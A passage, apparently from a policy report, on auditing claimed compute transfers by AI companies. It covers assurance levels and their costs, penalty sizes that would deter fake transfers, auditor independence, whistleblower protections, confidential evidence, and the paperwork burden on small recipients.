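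*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can support. Its cost estimates are very rough, and its dates are forecasts made in January 2026.

| Level | Main evidence | What it could reveal about transfers | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of queries to the model; company statements | Obvious contradictions | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
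| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with compute records, logs and interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all systems, with continuous monitoring and compute accounting | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

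The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. If a provider says its transfer has passed an "audit", that audit may therefore have been unable to detect a deliberate fake. The level has to appear next to the conclusion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for every audit report.

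A single small transfer is not worth auditing a whole company for. If a chip-hour costs $2, the laboratory's 50,000 chip-hours cost $100,000, a third of the price of the cheapest AAL-1 audit. A check limited to one record would cost far less and could use AAL-2 methods, such as reading compute records and interviewing staff.

Random audits are the best compromise for most transfers that earn a valuable exemption. The verifier should give each chip-hour, rather than each record, the same chance of selection. A provider then gains nothing by splitting one large fake transfer into ten small ones, because the audit is as likely to select at least one of the ten as it would have been to select the original.

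Continuous audits suit transfers whose use can change after delivery, such as a large cluster that the recipient could switch from testing to training overnight. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. For a transfer, the verifier might check ownership once a year, repeat an identity check whenever the model changes and read the usage meter every day. Any earlier conclusion should lapse when a fact it relied on changes. However, continuous audits intrude more on the recipient's work and give a dishonest operator time to learn what the monitoring misses.

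### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that faking a transfer gains a provider 10, in any unit of money. The verifier audits every transfer, and one audit in five finds the cheating. A provider that compares only average gains and losses will stop cheating if a fifth of the penalty is more than 10, so the penalty must exceed 50. In general:

minimum penalty = gain ÷ (share of transfers audited × chance that an audit finds the cheating)

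| Transfers audited | Audits that find the cheating | Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 5 | 20% | 50 |
| Half | 1 in 5 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 2% | 500 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 in 5 | 8% | 125 |

The formula assumes that a provider caught cheating keeps the original gain. If the provider has to give back the gain of 10, the additional penalty in the first row only needs to exceed 40.

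Existing penalties look small by this measure. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation deters cheating worth up to $200,000, or 100,000 chip-hours at $2 each. A company with 10,000 chips uses that many in ten hours. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and that would deter cheating worth up to $600,000. Companies also fear bad publicity and lawsuits, so these sums understate the total deterrent. But a fake transfer might not violate either law.

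Raising the penalty is cheaper than improving the audits, but it also hurts honest providers. If audits wrongly blame 2 per cent of them and the penalty is 50, an honest provider faces an expected penalty of 1 for each transfer, and some providers would stop making transfers. The penalty should therefore depend on conduct, with little or no penalty for a late form that the provider corrects and the full penalty for a forged log.

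A verifier that discovers one fake transfer can also review all of the provider's earlier claims. If each fake transfer has a 20 per cent chance of detection, a provider that fakes ten has an 89 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That review would put the credit for all its earlier claims at risk.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A defendant in the Supermicro-linked case allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, but a company can influence the result without doing so if it chooses its own auditor each year. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment never depend on the result, but recognises that this is not enough, because an auditor may still worry about losing future work. It called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid this dependence on the company. The White House accord's deadline is also the end of 2026, and its signatories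 will hire their own auditors.

California has begun to regulate the profession. Under a law signed in September 2026, nobody may conduct an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws from 2029 without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor may not

- have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity,
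- evaluate its own earlier work, or
- assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months.

Auditors must describe the limits of each audit in the report and keep their records for at least ten years. The law does not require companies to have an audit.

The rule on business interests matters because large consulting firms, such as Anthropic's evaluator Accenture, often have other business with the companies they would audit. Such a firm may do careful work, but a harsh report could lose it business worth more than the audit fee.

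The small size of the sector makes strict independence difficult. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees is often considered a threat to its independence. An auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, would get 16.7 per cent of its income from each, above both limits. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15 per cent limit and ten to meet the 10 per cent limit. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings.

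Checking transfers requires fewer rare skills than judging whether a model is dangerous. An accountant can compare bills with chip-hours, and an ordinary data-centre engineer can read serial numbers. The verifier could use such people for most of the work and reserve AI specialists for questions about purpose and model identity.

Having companies pay for audits without choosing the auditor would remove the main conflict of interest. Illinois and New York already make large developers pay towards the cost of administering their laws, as Cooley notes. A regulator could use a similar fee to pay auditors it chooses at random from a register. The company might be allowed to reject one auditor, in case it has close ties to a competitor. This system would still depend on the regulator keeping incompetent firms off the register. For that reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a separate body that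 can inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

### Staff who report

Staff who know what a computing job was really for can help a verifier only if they can speak safely. SB 53 gives some employees strong protection. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or has violated the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

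This protection has gaps when it comes to transfers. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the engineer who allocates chips. A fake donation of compute may neither create a catastrophic risk nor violate SB 53. The list of people to whom a covered employee may report also omits outside evaluators. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees too, but it concerns violations of law, and breaking a voluntary pledge may not be one.

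A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the last gap. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

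OpenAI denies retaliating. It says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo it released, the company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Companies need to punish leaks, and an employee can both raise a valid concern and mishandle a document. But the three employees warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

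A company could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, in advance, on what staff may tell an auditor. If it later dismisses someone who spoke to the auditor, it should give the verifier its reasons and the evidence for them. The auditor can also protect sources by choosing interviewees at random. If the auditor interviews 30 of the 300 people who work with the transferred chips, their managers can't tell whether any of them asked to talk.

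The recipient's employees need the same protection, since they may be the first to learn that promised chips never arrived. At the highest assurance level, *Frontier AI Auditing* would add rewards for people who disclose unaccounted-for compute. Rewards help make up for a lost career but also attract false reports, so the verifier should pay only after confirming the facts.

### Checking evidence that nobody may publish

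A full transfer record would contain trade secrets, such as serial numbers, system prompts and the names of unreleased models, but a verifier can check these without publishing them. The public could see the parties, amounts, dates and declared purpose. The regulator could see the whole record, and only the auditor would see the logs behind it. Illinois similarly divides its audit reports between the public and the state.

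Each party can give the verifier its sealed figures, and the verifier can announce only whether they match within the permitted margin. The parties publish a hash of each sealed field when they file, so that neither can change its figures before a dispute reaches court. SB 53 has a simpler safeguard, which requires developers who publish redacted documents to describe and justify each redaction where possible and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

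Some logs are too sensitive to leave the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers. Their members read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An auditor could similarly read the logs on the company's premises and take away only conclusions. Software can sometimes make reading the logs unnecessary. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations in secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

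If the company still refuses to show a file, the auditor should propose milder restrictions than withholding it entirely. If the company rejects every alternative without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. For example, if a provider won't let anyone see its scheduler records, the auditor should treat its claim to have delivered 50,000 chip-hours as unproven.

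### The cost to small recipients

Paperwork costs almost the same for a small transfer as for a large one. If a laboratory spends 20 hours on its record and staff time costs $60 an hour, the paperwork costs $1,200. That is 1.2 per cent of the value of 50,000 chip-hours at $2 each, but 120 per cent of the value of 500. A student group would be better off refusing an offer of 500 chip-hours. Providers might also prefer large recipients with compliance departments, although small ones may need free compute more.

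Exempting all small transfers would create a loophole. A provider could claim credit for a million chip-hours by reporting 2,000 gifts of 500 chip-hours each, many of them to groups that do not exist. A provider whose transfers add up to a large total should therefore be responsible for the full record, since it receives the benefit. Each small recipient would only confirm who it is, when its access began, how many chip-hours it used and what it used them for. It could copy the hours from its own job logs in a few minutes. The provider must not fill in the form for the recipient to sign, because the verifier would then have no independent account to check against the provider's report.

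The verifier can contact a random sample of the small recipients. As with dummy servers, 30 checks are very likely to expose the fraud if a tenth of the recipients are fictitious and the verifier can recognise them. Each check takes a real group perhaps half an hour, for a video call and a review of its job logs. A group that made an honest mistake on its form should be able to correct it without a fine.

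The provider, or a fund that providers contribute to, should pay for any deeper audit. A group that finds even the short form too much trouble could still accept the compute as an ordinary gift. The provider would then earn no exemption or credit for it, so nobody would need to verify the transfer.
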